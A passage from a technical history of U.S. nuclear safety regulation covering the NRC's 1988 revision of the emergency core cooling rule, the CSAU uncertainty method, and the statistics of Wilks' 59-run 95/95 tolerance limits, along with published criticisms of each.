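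A realistic calculation could also lead to weaker protection. The NRC recognized that lower calculated temperatures might allow owners to install less emergency cooling equipment, test it less often or give the emergency diesel generators more time to start. It expected the overall effect on safety to vary by plant. Because it considered a large break very unlikely, it thought the choice of method would have little effect on public risk.

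### The choice of a new rule

The NRC first announced plans to revise the rule in December 1978. Three Mile Island then took up the staff's time, and the work stopped until July 1981. By 1985 the staff was comparing five options:

- keep the rule as it was;
- make mainly procedural and minor technical changes;
- replace individual Appendix K models where research had shown them to be excessively pessimistic;
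- allow realistic models but lower the 2200 °F and 17% limits to cover their uncertainty;
- allow realistic models, keep the limits and require each analyst to estimate the uncertainty.

The staff chose the last option. It expected the uncertainty allowance to shrink as codes improved, without requiring another change to the rule. Appendix K would remain available to owners who did not want to switch.

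Warren Minners, who led the NRC's safety program evaluation branch, supported the change but called the treatment of uncertainty a "fatal flaw". The draft did not specify how pessimistic a value owners had to compare with the limits. He warned that without a number, reviewers would have to decide case by case. His colleague Bob Colmar had asked why the NRC should propose a rule whose main purpose was to save money. Minners answered that the savings would go to electricity customers, who had no one else to argue for them, and that the NRC was partly responsible for a rule it knew to be too strict.

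The NRC published the final rule in the Federal Register (1988) on 16 September, and it took effect on 17 October. Analysts who chose the new route had to show a "high level of probability" that the plant would meet the criteria.

The rule still contained no number, but in the explanation published with it, the NRC said the 95th percentile would be high enough. It had already accepted that level for a hybrid method in 1983. The NRC also acknowledged that the calculations were too complex to give a fully rigorous probability, so analysts had to state their simplifying assumptions for the staff to judge. This answered much of Minners's complaint, but the NRC did not specify how much confidence an analyst needed in an estimate based on a limited number of code runs.

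### The objections and the replies

The AEC had held a long hearing on the original rule, but the NRC asked for written comments on the proposed amendment and received 27 letters by the July 1987 deadline. Most of the general comments came from the nuclear industry and supported the change. Many companies had earlier said they would not support a revision that required another long hearing. An anonymous industry insider objected that the industry's experts would be afraid to comment. The NRC dismissed this objection because the writer gave no specific evidence, but the proposal did receive much less hostile questioning than the original rule.

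NRC Commissioner James Asselstine asked whether the rule should require an explicit amount of conservatism on top of the estimated uncertainty. Most respondents said that the uncertainty allowance was conservative enough. The NRC agreed and added that an extra margin would conflict with the aim of a realistic evaluation.

That reply is convincing for uncertainties that analysts have identified, since a second allowance would count them twice, but it is weaker for errors that nobody has found yet. An explicit reserve added after the realistic calculation could have covered some of those errors without making the physical model less realistic.

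Asselstine also suggested that power increases permitted by the change could put 5 to 10% more fission products in a core that might melt, and asked whether the NRC should forbid such increases until it had resolved all the open questions about severe accidents. Some commenters replied that the amount of fission products depends on burnup, not power. The NRC answered that this is true of long-lived products such as cesium, but that the amount of short-lived ones such as iodine rises with power. It expected power increases of no more than about 5%, because other equipment would limit the plants, and judged the added risk negligible compared with the uncertainty in how much radioactive material would escape.

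His last question was whether an independent body such as the American Physical Society should review the technical basis. The NRC thought the research had been reviewed enough, but it described its method for estimating uncertainty as new and mostly untried. The safeguards committee and a second group of reviewers had been broadly favorable, but the demonstration did not yet cover small breaks or the reflood phase of large ones, and some reviewers doubted that it could. The NRC went ahead because owners would not have to use its method and the staff expected to finish it before the first applications arrived.

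The safeguards committee had asked whether owners should be allowed to use Appendix K indefinitely. Seventeen of the 21 commenters who addressed this said yes, mostly because its conservatism was well known. The NRC agreed that both Appendix K and best-estimate methods gave adequate protection.

One late commenter objected that a rule based only on cost savings was illegal and that there was nothing wrong with large conservatisms. The NRC replied in the Federal Register that safety factors exist to cover uncertainty and should shrink as uncertainty does. It said that keeping an unnecessary margin could use up resources that would improve safety more elsewhere. It added that the uncertainty allowance and the acceptance criteria were still conservative.

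The same commenter objected that full-scale bypass data were not yet available, and cited General Electric's internal "Reed Report" of 1975, which had found poor understanding and small margins. The NRC answered that much of the report had been right in 1975, but that most of the relevant research came later. The remaining full-scale tests would only reduce the uncertainty, which analysts had to allow for in the meantime.

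### A formula that overstated cooling

The most revealing part of the 1988 decision concerned the Dougall-Rohsenow correlation, a formula that R. S. Dougall and W. M. Rohsenow published in 1963. It estimates how well a hot rod cools when a film of steam separates the metal from the water. Such formulas supply the heat-transfer coefficient, h, in the equation

q = h(T_w − T_s),

where q is the heat leaving each square meter of the surface, T_w is the temperature of the cladding and T_s is that of the coolant, usually taken at its boiling point. If h is too high, the calculated cladding is too cool. Suppose, for example, that a surface has to lose 50,000 watts per square meter. With h at 100 watts per square meter per degree, the cladding must be 500 °C hotter than the coolant. If the formula gives 120 instead, the answer is about 417 °C, which is 83 °C too low.

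The original Appendix K listed the Dougall-Rohsenow correlation as acceptable, but in 1988 the NRC barred new models from using it where it overstated cooling. Models the NRC had already approved could keep using it despite the known error.

The NRC's reason was that these models were still very pessimistic overall. It had compared their results with those of its own realistic codes, and the margin remained large even with the faulty formula. One commenter wanted the formula phased out unless further checks supported it. The NRC replied that its continued use created no safety concern, so it could not justify the cost of making every owner change the model and repeat the analysis.

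The permission ended if changes or corrections to a model reduced the calculated peak temperature by a net 50 °F (28 °C) or more from its value on 17 October 1988. The NRC explained that a lower calculated temperature could allow an owner to raise the peak power, and that it would not accept such an increase while the analysis contained a known optimistic error. The 50 °F figure was a judgment about how much surplus the models had.

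This test used the net change in the calculated peak, while the rule for reporting errors, which also had a 50 °F threshold, added the sizes of the changes. If one correction raised the calculated peak by 40 °F and another lowered it by 40 °F, the total for reporting was 80 °F, and the owner had to file a report within 30 days. The net change was zero, so the owner could still use Dougall-Rohsenow.

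In 1974 nobody had set aside a specific temperature margin for an optimistic formula of this kind. The surplus came from other assumptions, such as the bypass rule and the ban on early rewetting. It could cover the formula's error because they all affect the same calculated temperature. This was partly luck, but the AEC had also chosen broadly pessimistic assumptions because it knew its understanding was incomplete. Nobody could have shown that the surplus was large enough before the research of the following years.

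Margin with no stated purpose is also easy to count twice. An owner could treat it as room for more power while the regulator relied on it to cover an error. The 50 °F clause prevented this for one known formula but reserved no margin for undiscovered errors. The commenter who defended large conservatisms therefore had a stronger case than the NRC's reply allowed. Asselstine's explicit margin would also have provided such a reserve, but everyone could have seen its size, and the NRC would have had to decide openly before anyone used it.

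## 1988–1990: CSAU, the first full method for realistic analysis with stated uncertainty

The 1988 rule let plant owners use a realistic calculation if they estimated its uncertainty, but it did not specify how to do so. The NRC's own method was called Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty (CSAU). Boyack, Duffey and colleagues (1988) presented it in *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins Part 1* at a conference in October 1988, a month after the NRC published the rule. The full report, NRC's *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins* (1989), followed in December 1989 and ran to about 350 pages, including 17 appendices. The journal *Nuclear Engineering and Design* published a set of papers on the method in 1990.

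The NRC wanted to show that analysts could estimate the uncertainty of a whole accident calculation at a reasonable cost, and to give its staff practice in auditing the applications that plant owners would submit. The 1988 paper had ten authors, from the NRC, three national laboratories, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a private company, S. Levy, Inc. Carlson (2003), in *Realistic Large Break LOCA Methodology*, remarks that the group had no one from industry, presumably meaning the reactor manufacturers and plant owners who would have to use the method.

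### The fourteen steps

CSAU has three elements. In the first, analysts work out what a code has to calculate and check that it can:

1. Specify the accident.
2. Choose the plant.
3. List the physical processes that occur and rank them by importance.
4. Freeze the code, which means choosing one version and leaving it unchanged.
5. Assemble the documentation, including the origin, data and accuracy of each formula in the code.
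6. Compare the ranked list with the documentation and decide whether the code suits this accident.

In the second element, they test the code and set ranges for the uncertain quantities:

7. Choose the experiments for testing the code.
8. Divide the plant into calculation cells, and use the same kind of division for the test rigs.
9. Calculate the experiments and record how far the results are from the measurements.
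10. Compare rigs of different sizes to find errors that change with scale.

In the third, they find the effect on the plant:

11. Estimate how far the reactor's condition at the start of the accident could differ from the expected one.
12. Recalculate the accident with the uncertain inputs set to different values.
13. Combine the effects, and add separate corrections for errors that the varied inputs do not cover.
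14. State the total uncertainty.

Steps 4 and 8 stop analysts from making a code look more accurate than it is. If they could adjust the formulas or the cells to suit each experiment, the code would match every test, but they would learn little from those matches about the plant calculation. TRAC's close match with LOFT test L2-3, for example, had depended on a change of formula. However, freezing the code means that any error found during the analysis has to stay in.

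### From about 50 processes to seven inputs

The group demonstrated CSAU on a large cold-leg break in a Westinghouse plant with four cooling circuits. A cold leg is a pipe that carries cooled water back to the reactor vessel. The group simulated the break with the code TRAC-PF1/MOD1, version 14.3.

Step 3 produces a phenomena identification and ranking table (PIRT). Experts went through the plant part by part, from the fuel rods to the break, and listed what could happen in each. To rank the list they used the Analytical Hierarchical Process, a technique for turning subjective comparisons into numbers. Experts judge two processes at a time and say how many times more important one is than the other. Suppose that process A matters twice as much as B and six times as much as C, and that B matters three times as much as C. The weights are then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In general, the judgments form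 a matrix A, and the weights w satisfy

Aw = λw,

where λ is the largest number for which a solution exists. If all the judgments agree with one another, λ equals the number of processes. Contradictory judgments make it larger, so analysts can measure how consistent the experts were. The calculation cannot tell them whether the experts were right.

Six items ranked highest: flow through the break, heat stored in the fuel and its release, coolant pump behavior with a steam-water mixture, steam binding, loss of emergency water through the break, and the effects of noncondensable gas. Steam binding and the loss of emergency water mattered only during reflood.

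Each of these still involved several numbers in the code. For the heat stored in the fuel alone, the group identified eight or so, including the heat capacity of the cladding and the distribution of power inside a pellet. A simple model of a single fuel rod, developed at Brookhaven National Laboratory, showed which of them the group could leave alone. For the blowdown peak, seven inputs remained:

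- the power of the hottest rod relative to the average;
- how easily heat crosses the gap between the pellets and the cladding;
- how well the fuel itself conducts heat;
- how well heat passes from the rod to the coolant;
- a multiplier on the flow through the break;
- the performance of the pumps;
- the temperature below which water can wet hot cladding again.

Decay heat is not on the list, since the first peak comes mainly from stored heat.

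The group then treated every value within an input's range as equally likely, because it found nothing in the literature to suggest that any input followed a particular distribution. This is cautious in one way, because it gives values near the ends of the range more weight than a bell curve would. But it also treats values outside the range as impossible, so the final result depends heavily on where the experts placed the ends.

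### The fitted surface

The group did not have enough computing time to find the 95th percentile directly, by drawing random values for all seven inputs, running the code, and repeating this thousands of times. If a run took ten hours, 50,000 runs would occupy one computer for 57 years. Limits on computing time also influenced the number of cells in the plant model and led the group to leave out some details of the hottest channel in the core, although TRAC could have modeled them.

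The group therefore used TRAC to calculate 184 peak temperatures and fitted mathematical formulas, called response surfaces, to the results. The paper does not give the number of code runs that produced them. The group changed one input from its normal value in 22 cases, two in 98, three in 57 and four in 7. It needed to change inputs in combination because they can reinforce or offset each other. Poor heat conduction in the fuel, for instance, matters more in a rod that produces more power.

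A common type of response surface has the form

T ≈ a₀ + Σ aᵢxᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ,

where T is the peak temperature, the x's are the inputs, and the last sum covers their squares and the products of each pair. With n inputs, this formula has 1 + 2n + n(n − 1)/2 coefficients, and analysts need at least one calculated temperature for each. Seven inputs require 36 coefficients, but 50 inputs would require 1,326. This is why the list had to be short: the cost of fitting a surface grows roughly with the square of the number of inputs.

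Once the surface existed, evaluating it took almost no time. A computer drew 50,000 random sets of inputs and read a temperature for each from the surface, a procedure called Monte Carlo sampling. Boyack and colleagues found that 50,000 samples gave stable results. About 2,500 of the temperatures lie above the surface's true 95th percentile, give or take about 50, so random sampling adds little error. But that precision applies only to the surface, which can differ from the code.

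The difference is most serious where the code's result changes abruptly, as it can between cases with and without early rewetting. In an invented example, a code gives 650 °C when a single input, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, is below 0.9, and 810 °C when it is above. One case in ten gives 810 °C, so the 95th percentile is 810 °C. The straight line that best fits the code's results has a 95th percentile of about 705 °C, and the best-fitting parabola has one of about 746 °C. Sampling the parabola more times would still give an answer more than 60 °C too low. Extra code runs near the jump would reveal the problem, but the analyst would have to suspect a jump to know to run them there.

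### The results

A large break can produce three temperature peaks, one in blowdown and two in reflood. The group fitted surfaces for these peaks, then added five corrections for effects it had not varied. It estimated the corrections separately, with calculations meant to give an upper bound.

| Temperature (°C) | Blowdown | First reflood peak | Second reflood peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean from the fitted surface | 628 | 526 | 403 |
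| 95th percentile from the fitted surface | 786 | 759 | 724 |
| Correction for the hottest channel | +35 | +14 | −8 |
| Correction for nitrogen dissolved in the emergency water | none | +10 | +10 |
| Correction for an error in a heat-transfer formula | +26 | +47 | +89 |
| Correction for steam binding | none | −5 | +59 |
| Correction for lost emergency water | none | −19 | −19 |
| Total mean | 689 | 572 | 534 |
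| Total 95th percentile | 847 | 806 | 856 |

Some totals differ by 1 °C from the sum of the entries because of rounding. The highest value in the bottom row is 856 °C (1572 °F), which is 349 °C (628 °F) below the acceptance criterion. The group considered only this criterion because the cladding hardly oxidizes at such temperatures.

The average temperature falls from peak to peak, but the uncertainty grows. Before the corrections, the 95th percentile is 158 °C above the mean in blowdown and 321 °C above it at the second reflood peak. By then, the calculation has run longer and depends on more processes that the code models poorly. After the corrections, the second reflood peak has the highest 95th percentile despite having the lowest average. An analyst who ran the code once with the most likely inputs would have seen a second reflood peak more than 200 °C below the blowdown peak and considered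 blowdown the main concern.

Appendix K also overestimates the later temperature peaks most. Boyack and colleagues describe a 1977 Idaho study that started with a licensing calculation and removed five pessimistic assumptions one after another. The reflood peak fell by about 700 °F (390 °C) in total, while the blowdown peak hardly changed.

The largest single correction, 89 °C, was for a programming mistake in TRAC. The programmers had implemented Forslund and Rohsenow's formula for the cooling of hot metal by droplets in a way that overstated the cooling. Because the code was frozen, the group left the mistake in place and added its estimated effect to the result. CSAU listed the error on its own line in the table, so a reader could see how much lower the result would be once someone repaired the code. Owners who kept the Dougall-Rohsenow formula in their older models did not have to state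 the size of its error.

The bottom row is less exact than it appears, for two reasons. First, the group added the same correction to the mean and to the 95th percentile, as if it knew each correction precisely. Second, the table treats the three peaks separately, but the acceptance criterion applies to the highest temperature in the whole accident. A case with a mild blowdown peak can have a severe reflood peak, so more than 5% of accidents could exceed 856 °C at some point even if no single peak does so more than 5% of the time. Neither problem threatened the conclusion that this plant met the limit, because it had 349 °C to spare, but both would have mattered for a plant near the limit.

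### Scale

The group relied on the full-scale German tests of emergency water loss to choose what to correct. Researchers at Brookhaven compared TRAC with tests at one-fifteenth, two-fifteenths and one-fifth of full size and at full scale. The code predicted that too much water would reach the bottom of the vessel in the small rigs and too little at full size. Analysts with only the small-rig results would have concluded that TRAC was too optimistic and raised the calculated temperature, when the correct adjustment was to lower it by 19 °C.

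In this case the results from the small rigs were conservative, but that is not guaranteed in general. Boyack and colleagues therefore would not assume that a code was as accurate for a power station as it was for small integral tests such as LOFT. They used those tests to check whether the estimated uncertainty looked reasonable. Full-scale measurements existed for only a few processes, so for the rest the group still had to judge how far the small-scale results applied.

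### Criticism of the short list

The NRC later funded research that questioned the ranking step. In *Integrated Methodology for Thermal-Hydraulics Code Uncertainty Analysis*, Pourgol-Mohammad, Mosleh and Modarres (2007) objected that CSAU reduces about 50 processes to five or six. They argued that if each of the excluded processes contributes 2 to 5% of the total uncertainty, together they could matter almost as much as those CSAU keeps.

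Whether that is true depends on how the small contributions combine. Suppose that 45 omitted processes each have an effect 2% as large as the calculated uncertainty. If they all push the temperature in the same direction, they add 90%, which fits the objection. If they are independent, some raise the temperature while others lower it, and the total uncertainty grows by a factor of

√(1 + 45 × 0.02²) ≈ 1.01,

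or about 1%. Even at 5% each, the increase would be only about 5%. The processes in a reactor are not fully independent, because they share the same water and steam, so the real figure probably lies somewhere between these extremes. The objection is strongest where the omitted processes have a common cause, such as a general tendency of the code to overstate cooling.

Kovtonyuk, Petruzzi and D'Auria (2011), in *Error Sources Considered in the "UMAE Driven" CIAU Methodology*, raised the similar objection that methods like CSAU vary only a manageable few of roughly 100,000 possible inputs. But most of those inputs must have a negligible effect, or no one could calculate the accident. They worked on a rival method that extrapolates from a code's errors in earlier tests instead of choosing inputs to vary. That method also requires judgment about which tests resemble the plant closely enough.

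Boyack and colleagues had defended screening in their original paper, arguing that quantifying every process would take too many resources and that some processes influence the plant more than others. Analysts had to justify and document their ranking so that others could challenge it, and the method included outside peer review. These are good safeguards against a careless ranking, but they offer less protection against a process that no expert has thought of, since reviewers with the same training are likely to overlook it too.

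Another paper in the 1990 series, *Quantifying reactor safety margins. Pt. 6*, provided a partial check by estimating the cladding temperature from physical arguments and engineering formulas, without a large code, and comparing the resulting uncertainty with the one from the code. Such a check can expose errors in the code or in the fitted surface. But the simpler method was based on what the group had learned from CSAU about which processes dominate, so it was unlikely to reveal a dominant process that the ranking had missed.

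Pourgol-Mohammad and colleagues proposed a different remedy. They would rank processes by uncertainty as well as importance, then adjust the final distribution using measurements from tests of a whole cooling system. All the omitted processes occur in such a test, including any that nobody listed, so the adjustment can capture some of their combined effect if they behave in the plant as they do in the test rig.

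CSAU was also hard to reproduce. Two teams can follow all fourteen steps and still rank the processes differently, choose different ranges and fit different surfaces. Boyack and colleagues acknowledged that CSAU does not fully prescribe the details. They saw it as a framework for reviewers to compare alternatives and check that nothing was missing. Reviewers can use the documentation to find where two teams diverged, but not to determine which was right. Researchers later tested reproducibility by giving several teams the same problem.

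### What the regulatory guides kept

In May 1989 the NRC drew on its experience to advise plant owners in Regulatory Guide 1.157, *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989). It cited its own method as one example and left owners free to propose others. The safeguards committee, which had finished reviewing CSAU that January (ACRS, *Code Scaling, Applicability, and Uncertainty (CSAU) Methodology for Determination of Uncertainty*, 1989), agreed with the guide.

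The guide reverses the logic of Appendix K. A formula in the code should predict the average of the experimental data instead of a conservative value. Analysts do not have to combine conditions that cannot occur together, such as the uneven power of fresh fuel and the decay heat of old fuel. They should compare the code with tests at several scales and check quantities besides the peak temperature, because two errors can cancel out, as they did in the prediction of LOFT test L2-5.

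The guide was stricter than the NRC's own demonstration on two points. It says analysts should normally treat a process missing from the code as part of the uncertainty, whereas the CSAU group had added a fixed correction for dissolved nitrogen. It also says owners should improve a code whose predictions for a full-size reactor are too optimistic. An owner who copied the demonstration, including its 59 °C correction for steam binding, might therefore have had trouble getting approval.

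The guide's requirements for confidence were looser. The NRC chose the 95% probability level mainly because it already used that level for other limits on reactor cooling. If the results followed a normal distribution, an owner could use the mean plus two standard deviations. In a perfectly known normal distribution, 97.7% of results fall below that value, and the NRC regarded the extra 2.7 percentage points as an allowance for not knowing the distribution exactly. Owners who used this shortcut did not have to state a confidence level, but the NRC asked for more care as the result came closer to 2200 °F.

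CSAU soon became a standard for judging other methods. When Westinghouse submitted a realistic method for large breaks, the Idaho laboratory checked it for the NRC against the rule, the guide and CSAU. *Historical perspectives of BEPU research in US* recounts how the NRC later developed CSAU into the Evaluation Model Development and Assessment Process (EMDAP), which the agency issued in 2005 as Regulatory Guide 1.203.

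EMDAP applies to many kinds of accidents and disturbances, and it starts earlier than CSAU. A CSAU analyst checks whether a finished code is good enough, while an EMDAP developer ranks the processes first and then builds or adapts the code to suit them. EMDAP keeps CSAU's ranking table, planned set of experiments, attention to scale and final judgment of adequacy. According to a Nuclear Engineering International article on a newer Westinghouse method, a code has to model the highly ranked processes accurately. An error in the ranking can therefore now affect the design of the code as well as the estimate of its uncertainty.

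The fitted surface did not last as well. Pourgol-Mohammad and colleagues describe a later Westinghouse method, ASTRUM, as very similar to CSAU except in its statistics. Analysts using ASTRUM draw random values for all the inputs at once and run the code itself on each set, so the number of runs no longer depends on the number of inputs.

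## 1990–2005: the 59-run rule and what a 95/95 result guarantees

ASTRUM follows an approach from Germany. In *Uncertainty Analysis Becoming Common Practice in Safety Assessment* (2010), Glaeser says his own organization, GRS, was the first to propose it for reactor codes. GRS built on a 1941 result by the American statistician Samuel Wilks, who showed how large a sample has to be for its extremes to enclose a chosen share of a population with a chosen probability. A 1990 GRS report described a computer program for drawing such conclusions from large codes.

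With Wilks' formula, an analyst needs only 59 code runs to state a 95/95 tolerance limit for the peak cladding temperature. *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools* (2019), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity and its good fit with existing regulation.

### Where the number 59 comes from

The analyst draws a random value for every uncertain input, runs the code and records the peak cladding temperature. After doing this 59 times, the analyst reports the highest temperature. That value is too low only if it lies below the true 95th percentile, which happens only if all 59 runs fall below that percentile.

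A single run falls below the 95th percentile with probability 0.95. The runs are independent, so the chance that all n of them do so is 0.95ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the analyst needs

1 − 0.95ⁿ ≥ 0.95, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4.

The confidence is 94.9% with 58 runs and 95.2% with 59. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* (Pál and Makai, 2002) rounds the required number of runs down to 58, but engineers use 59.

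The argument holds whether the temperatures form a bell curve, a lopsided curve or two separate humps, because 5% always lie above the 95th percentile. This removes a weakness of the fitted surface in CSAU, which could smooth over a sudden jump in the code's results. If one case in ten jumps to a higher temperature, 59 runs have a 99.8% chance of including at least one such case.

The analyst can also report a lower-ranked value, such as the second or third largest, after making more runs. Statisticians call values identified by their rank order statistics. If γ is the share of outcomes to be covered, the confidence β for the k-th largest of n values is

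β = 1 − Σ C(n, j) (1 − γ)ʲ γⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to k − 1,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of n. The sum is the chance that fewer than k runs exceed the percentile, in which case the reported value is too low. For a 95/95 limit, the second largest value requires 93 runs, the third 124, the fourth 153 and the fifth 181.

### Why the number of inputs does not matter

The CSAU group had to keep its list of inputs short, but Wilks's formula does not depend on the number of inputs. The possible outcomes of the accident can be pictured as tickets in an urn, each marked with a temperature. The inputs determine the temperatures, but the chance of drawing a ticket from the hottest 5% is 5% whether there are seven inputs or seventy.

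Analysts can therefore vary every input they consider uncertain without first deciding which ones matter. The Hungarian researchers Guba and Trosztel used the German code ATHLET to simulate a pipe break in a test rig, and their calculations suggest that varying every uncertain input is useful. Pál and Makai (2005), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, report that some "innocent looking" inputs, such as wall roughness and the number of bubbles per unit volume, considerably changed the calculated water levels. A panel of experts might well have left those inputs out. In the GRS method, analysts rank the inputs after the runs by how strongly each one influences the results.

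Glaeser writes that input ranges affect the calculated uncertainty much more than the shape of the distribution within each range, and that analysts must therefore justify the ranges carefully. If a range is too narrow, the sample will exclude some of the hottest cases, no matter how many runs analysts do.

### A worked example

Consider again the invented plant whose peak cladding temperature averages 800 °C and has a true 95th percentile of 950 °C. An analyst who knows neither figure makes 59 runs. The ten highest results, in °C, are

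980, 962, 949, 941, 930, 921, 915, 908, 902 and 897.

The analyst reports 980 °C, which is 224 °C below the acceptance criterion. Two runs in this sample exceeded the true 95th percentile, compared with an average of about three per sample.

The analyst might prefer to report 962 °C, but the second largest of 59 values gives only 80% confidence. For 95% confidence, the plan has to include 34 more runs. If none of these exceeds 957 °C, the second largest of the 93 values is 962 °C, and the reported temperature falls by 18 °C. The extra runs lower the reported temperature in about 63% of cases, but raise it in the 13% of cases where the two highest values are both among the new runs.

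The largest result from 59 runs usually covers much more than 95% of possible outcomes. The 59 results divide the possible outcomes into 60 groups, one below the lowest result, one above the highest and 58 in between. Each group contains 1/60 of the outcomes on average, so the highest result covers an average of 59/60, or 98.3%. In general, the k-th largest of n results covers (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1) of the outcomes on average.

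The table shows the benefit of using higher ranks if the invented plant's temperatures follow a normal distribution. The average temperatures are calculated with multipliers from Hallee and Metzroth's *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (2017).

| Runs | Value reported | Average share of outcomes covered | Average reported temperature | Temperature that 1 analyst in 20 would exceed |
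|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | Largest | 98.3% | 1011 °C | 1085 °C |
| 93 | Second largest | 97.9% | 993 °C | 1043 °C |
| 124 | Third largest | 97.6% | 985 °C | 1026 °C |
| 153 | Fourth largest | 97.4% | 981 °C | 1016 °C |
| 181 | Fifth largest | 97.3% | 978 °C | 1009 °C |

All five limits have at least 95% confidence of covering 95% of outcomes, so the additional runs do not make the result safer. They bring the reported value closer to the true 950 °C and make it depend less on luck. This matters little to a plant with 200 °C to spare, but it may matter a lot to one with almost none.

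Hallee and Metzroth recommended 153 runs for a code at the Idaho National Laboratory, because each further rank brought a smaller benefit. With 153 runs, the reported value is on average 21% further above the mean than the true 95th percentile is. An earlier method had reduced the error to about 3% but took 1,200 runs.

An analyst who knows the shape of the distribution can get a similar limit from fewer runs. If the distribution is normal, the mean of 59 results plus 2.02 times their standard deviation is a 95/95 limit. For the invented plant, this limit would average about 984 °C, roughly the same as the limit given by the third largest of 124 results.

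The shape of the distribution is hard to know. Shimooke and Matsumoto (1977) calculated loss-of-coolant accidents in a boiling water reactor and found that the peak cladding temperature was normally distributed, but the maximum oxidation followed a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of high values. Two results of the same accident can therefore need different formulas. If the distribution of real temperatures has two humps, because the rods rewet early in some cases and not in others, the guarantee from a formula for the normal distribution no longer holds.

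### Why 95 and 95

The NRC borrowed the 95% figure from older cooling limits, and the mathematics does not favor it over any other. For one of those limits, the NRC's reviewers already asked for a 95% probability, at a 95% confidence level, that a film of steam would not cover the hottest rod in the core.

Wilks's method requires a stated confidence level because the number of runs depends on it. The shortcut in the NRC's 1989 guide does not require one. Ninety-five percent probably became the standard because it was already familiar.

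The same 59 runs support many pairs of coverage and confidence, and 95/95 is only one of them. Pál and Makai (2013), in *Remarks on the Statistical Aspects of the Safety Analysis*, point out that the largest value also covers 98% of outcomes with 70% confidence. It covers 90% with 99.8% confidence, and 99% with 45% confidence.

Raising the confidence takes far fewer additional runs than raising the coverage. An analyst who wants 99% confidence of covering 95% of outcomes needs 90 runs, 31 more than the standard 59. Covering 99% of outcomes with 95% confidence takes 299 runs, and covering 99% with 99% confidence takes 459.

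### The same analysis repeated a thousand times

Pál and Makai tested the method on a log-normal distribution with a known 95th percentile of 27.7. They drew 1,000 samples of 58 values each and recorded the largest value in each sample. The lowest of these maxima was 22.6 and the highest was 132.3, almost five times the true percentile.

In theory, 949 of the 1,000 maxima should exceed the 95th percentile, and exactly 949 did, so the guarantee held. The other 51 did not fall far short, and even the lowest, 22.6, covered about 89% of the distribution.

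Pál and Makai were more concerned about the scatter. They had first drawn one sample, with a maximum of about 45, and 224 of the next 1,000 samples had higher maxima. They asked whether the users of the 95/95 rule had intended this, and concluded that a larger safety margin was needed. But a maximum of 45 covers more than 99.5% of this distribution, so in a real analysis it would have been a very cautious value, as would the 224 higher maxima.

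Pál and Makai sharpened the objection in a 2013 paper, pointing out that if someone repeats a 59-run analysis, the new maximum is higher than the old one half the time. A regulator who checks an owner's analysis with fresh random numbers therefore has an even chance of finding less margin than the owner reported. Pál and Makai consider this a failure of repeatability, a basic requirement of safety analysis in their view.

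The 50% figure is a weak argument by itself, because any two independent estimates made in the same way are equally likely to come out in either order, however precise they are. The size of the disagreement matters more. For the invented plant, nine analysts in ten would report a temperature between 950 °C and 1085 °C with 59 runs, and between 950 °C and 1009 °C with 181 runs. An owner who reports 980 °C and a regulator who finds 1050 °C have both applied the method correctly, and both values are well below 1204 °C.

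The scatter becomes a practical problem near the limit. After its 10% power increase, the invented plant has a 95th percentile of 1070 °C. If the outcomes are normally distributed, only about one in 1,100 exceeds the 1204 °C limit. Yet about one analysis in 19 would give a result above that limit. The owner of a plant that easily meets the standard would have to explain a failed analysis, and would be tempted to run it again.

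### Rerunning until a result passes

The confidence level applies to a single analysis with a fixed number of runs. Suppose that slightly more than 5% of a plant's possible outcomes exceed the criterion, so the plant should fail. A 59-run analysis will still pass it 4.8% of the time. If the owner can repeat the analysis privately and submit only a favorable result, the chance of passing rises to 22% with five attempts and 39% with ten.

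Honest analysts can weaken the guarantee too. Suppose an analyst makes 59 runs, finds one result above the criterion, and then makes 34 more in order to use the second largest of the 93 results. Either rule gives 95% confidence if the analyst chooses it in advance. But switching to the second rule only when the first fails gives the analyst two chances to pass, which lowers the confidence to about 92.5%.

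The remedy is to choose the number of runs, the rank and the random seed before seeing any results. Every run then has to count, including those in which the code crashes. If crashes are more common in severe cases, leaving out the crashed runs makes the plant look safer than it is.

### How bad the other 5% can be

A 95/95 limit does not describe the outcomes above the 95th percentile. Two plants could both have a 95th percentile of 950 °C, even if the worst possible outcome is 1000 °C in the first and 3% of outcomes reach 1400 °C in the second. Both plants would meet the standard. About one in six 59-run analyses of the second plant would include no run that reached 1400 °C, so the report would not show that such temperatures were possible.

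Pál and Makai tested this weakness on an imaginary device with 2,500 equally likely states, of which 25, or 1%, violated a safety limit. Most of the violations were minor or moderate, but three were severe. They drew 59 states at random, noted the worst, and repeated this 100 times. They found no violation in 55 of the trials and a severe one in only seven. When they drew 90 states per trial, 45 trials missed every violation, and when they drew about 460, only one did.

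By the 95/95 standard, the 55 clean trials led to the correct conclusion that the system is safe, because the standard requires 95% of the states to meet the limit and 99% do. Pál and Makai call these conclusions false, but their objection is really to the standard. Anyone who wants to find rare dangerous states needs a stricter standard, which requires many more draws. It takes 299 random draws to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 25 bad states, and almost 7,500 to have the same chance of finding the single worst one.

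Regulators can defend tolerating the 5% for a large pipe break because the break itself is very unlikely and exceeding the criterion does not necessarily damage the core. The argument would be much weaker for an event that happens every year.

### Counting passes instead of reporting a temperature

Pál and Makai proposed replacing the tolerance limit with the sign test. The analyst counts how many of N runs stay below the acceptance criterion and ignores how far below it they are. If k runs pass, the analyst looks for the smallest share of passing outcomes, p, that is still consistent with such a good result. At 95% confidence, p is the solution of

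Σ C(N, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʲ = 0.05, summed from j = k to N.

For 100 runs, the results are as follows:

| Runs that pass, out of 100 | Share of all outcomes that pass, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | At least 97.0% |
| 99 | At least 95.3% |
| 98 | At least 93.8% |
| 95 | At least 89.8% |
| 90 | At least 83.6% |

An analyst with 100 runs can therefore accept one failure, but not two, and still meet the 95/95 standard. Pál and Makai also give an approximate formula for larger samples, but it is slightly too lenient. For example, it accepts 108 passes out of 110, while the exact formula requires 109.

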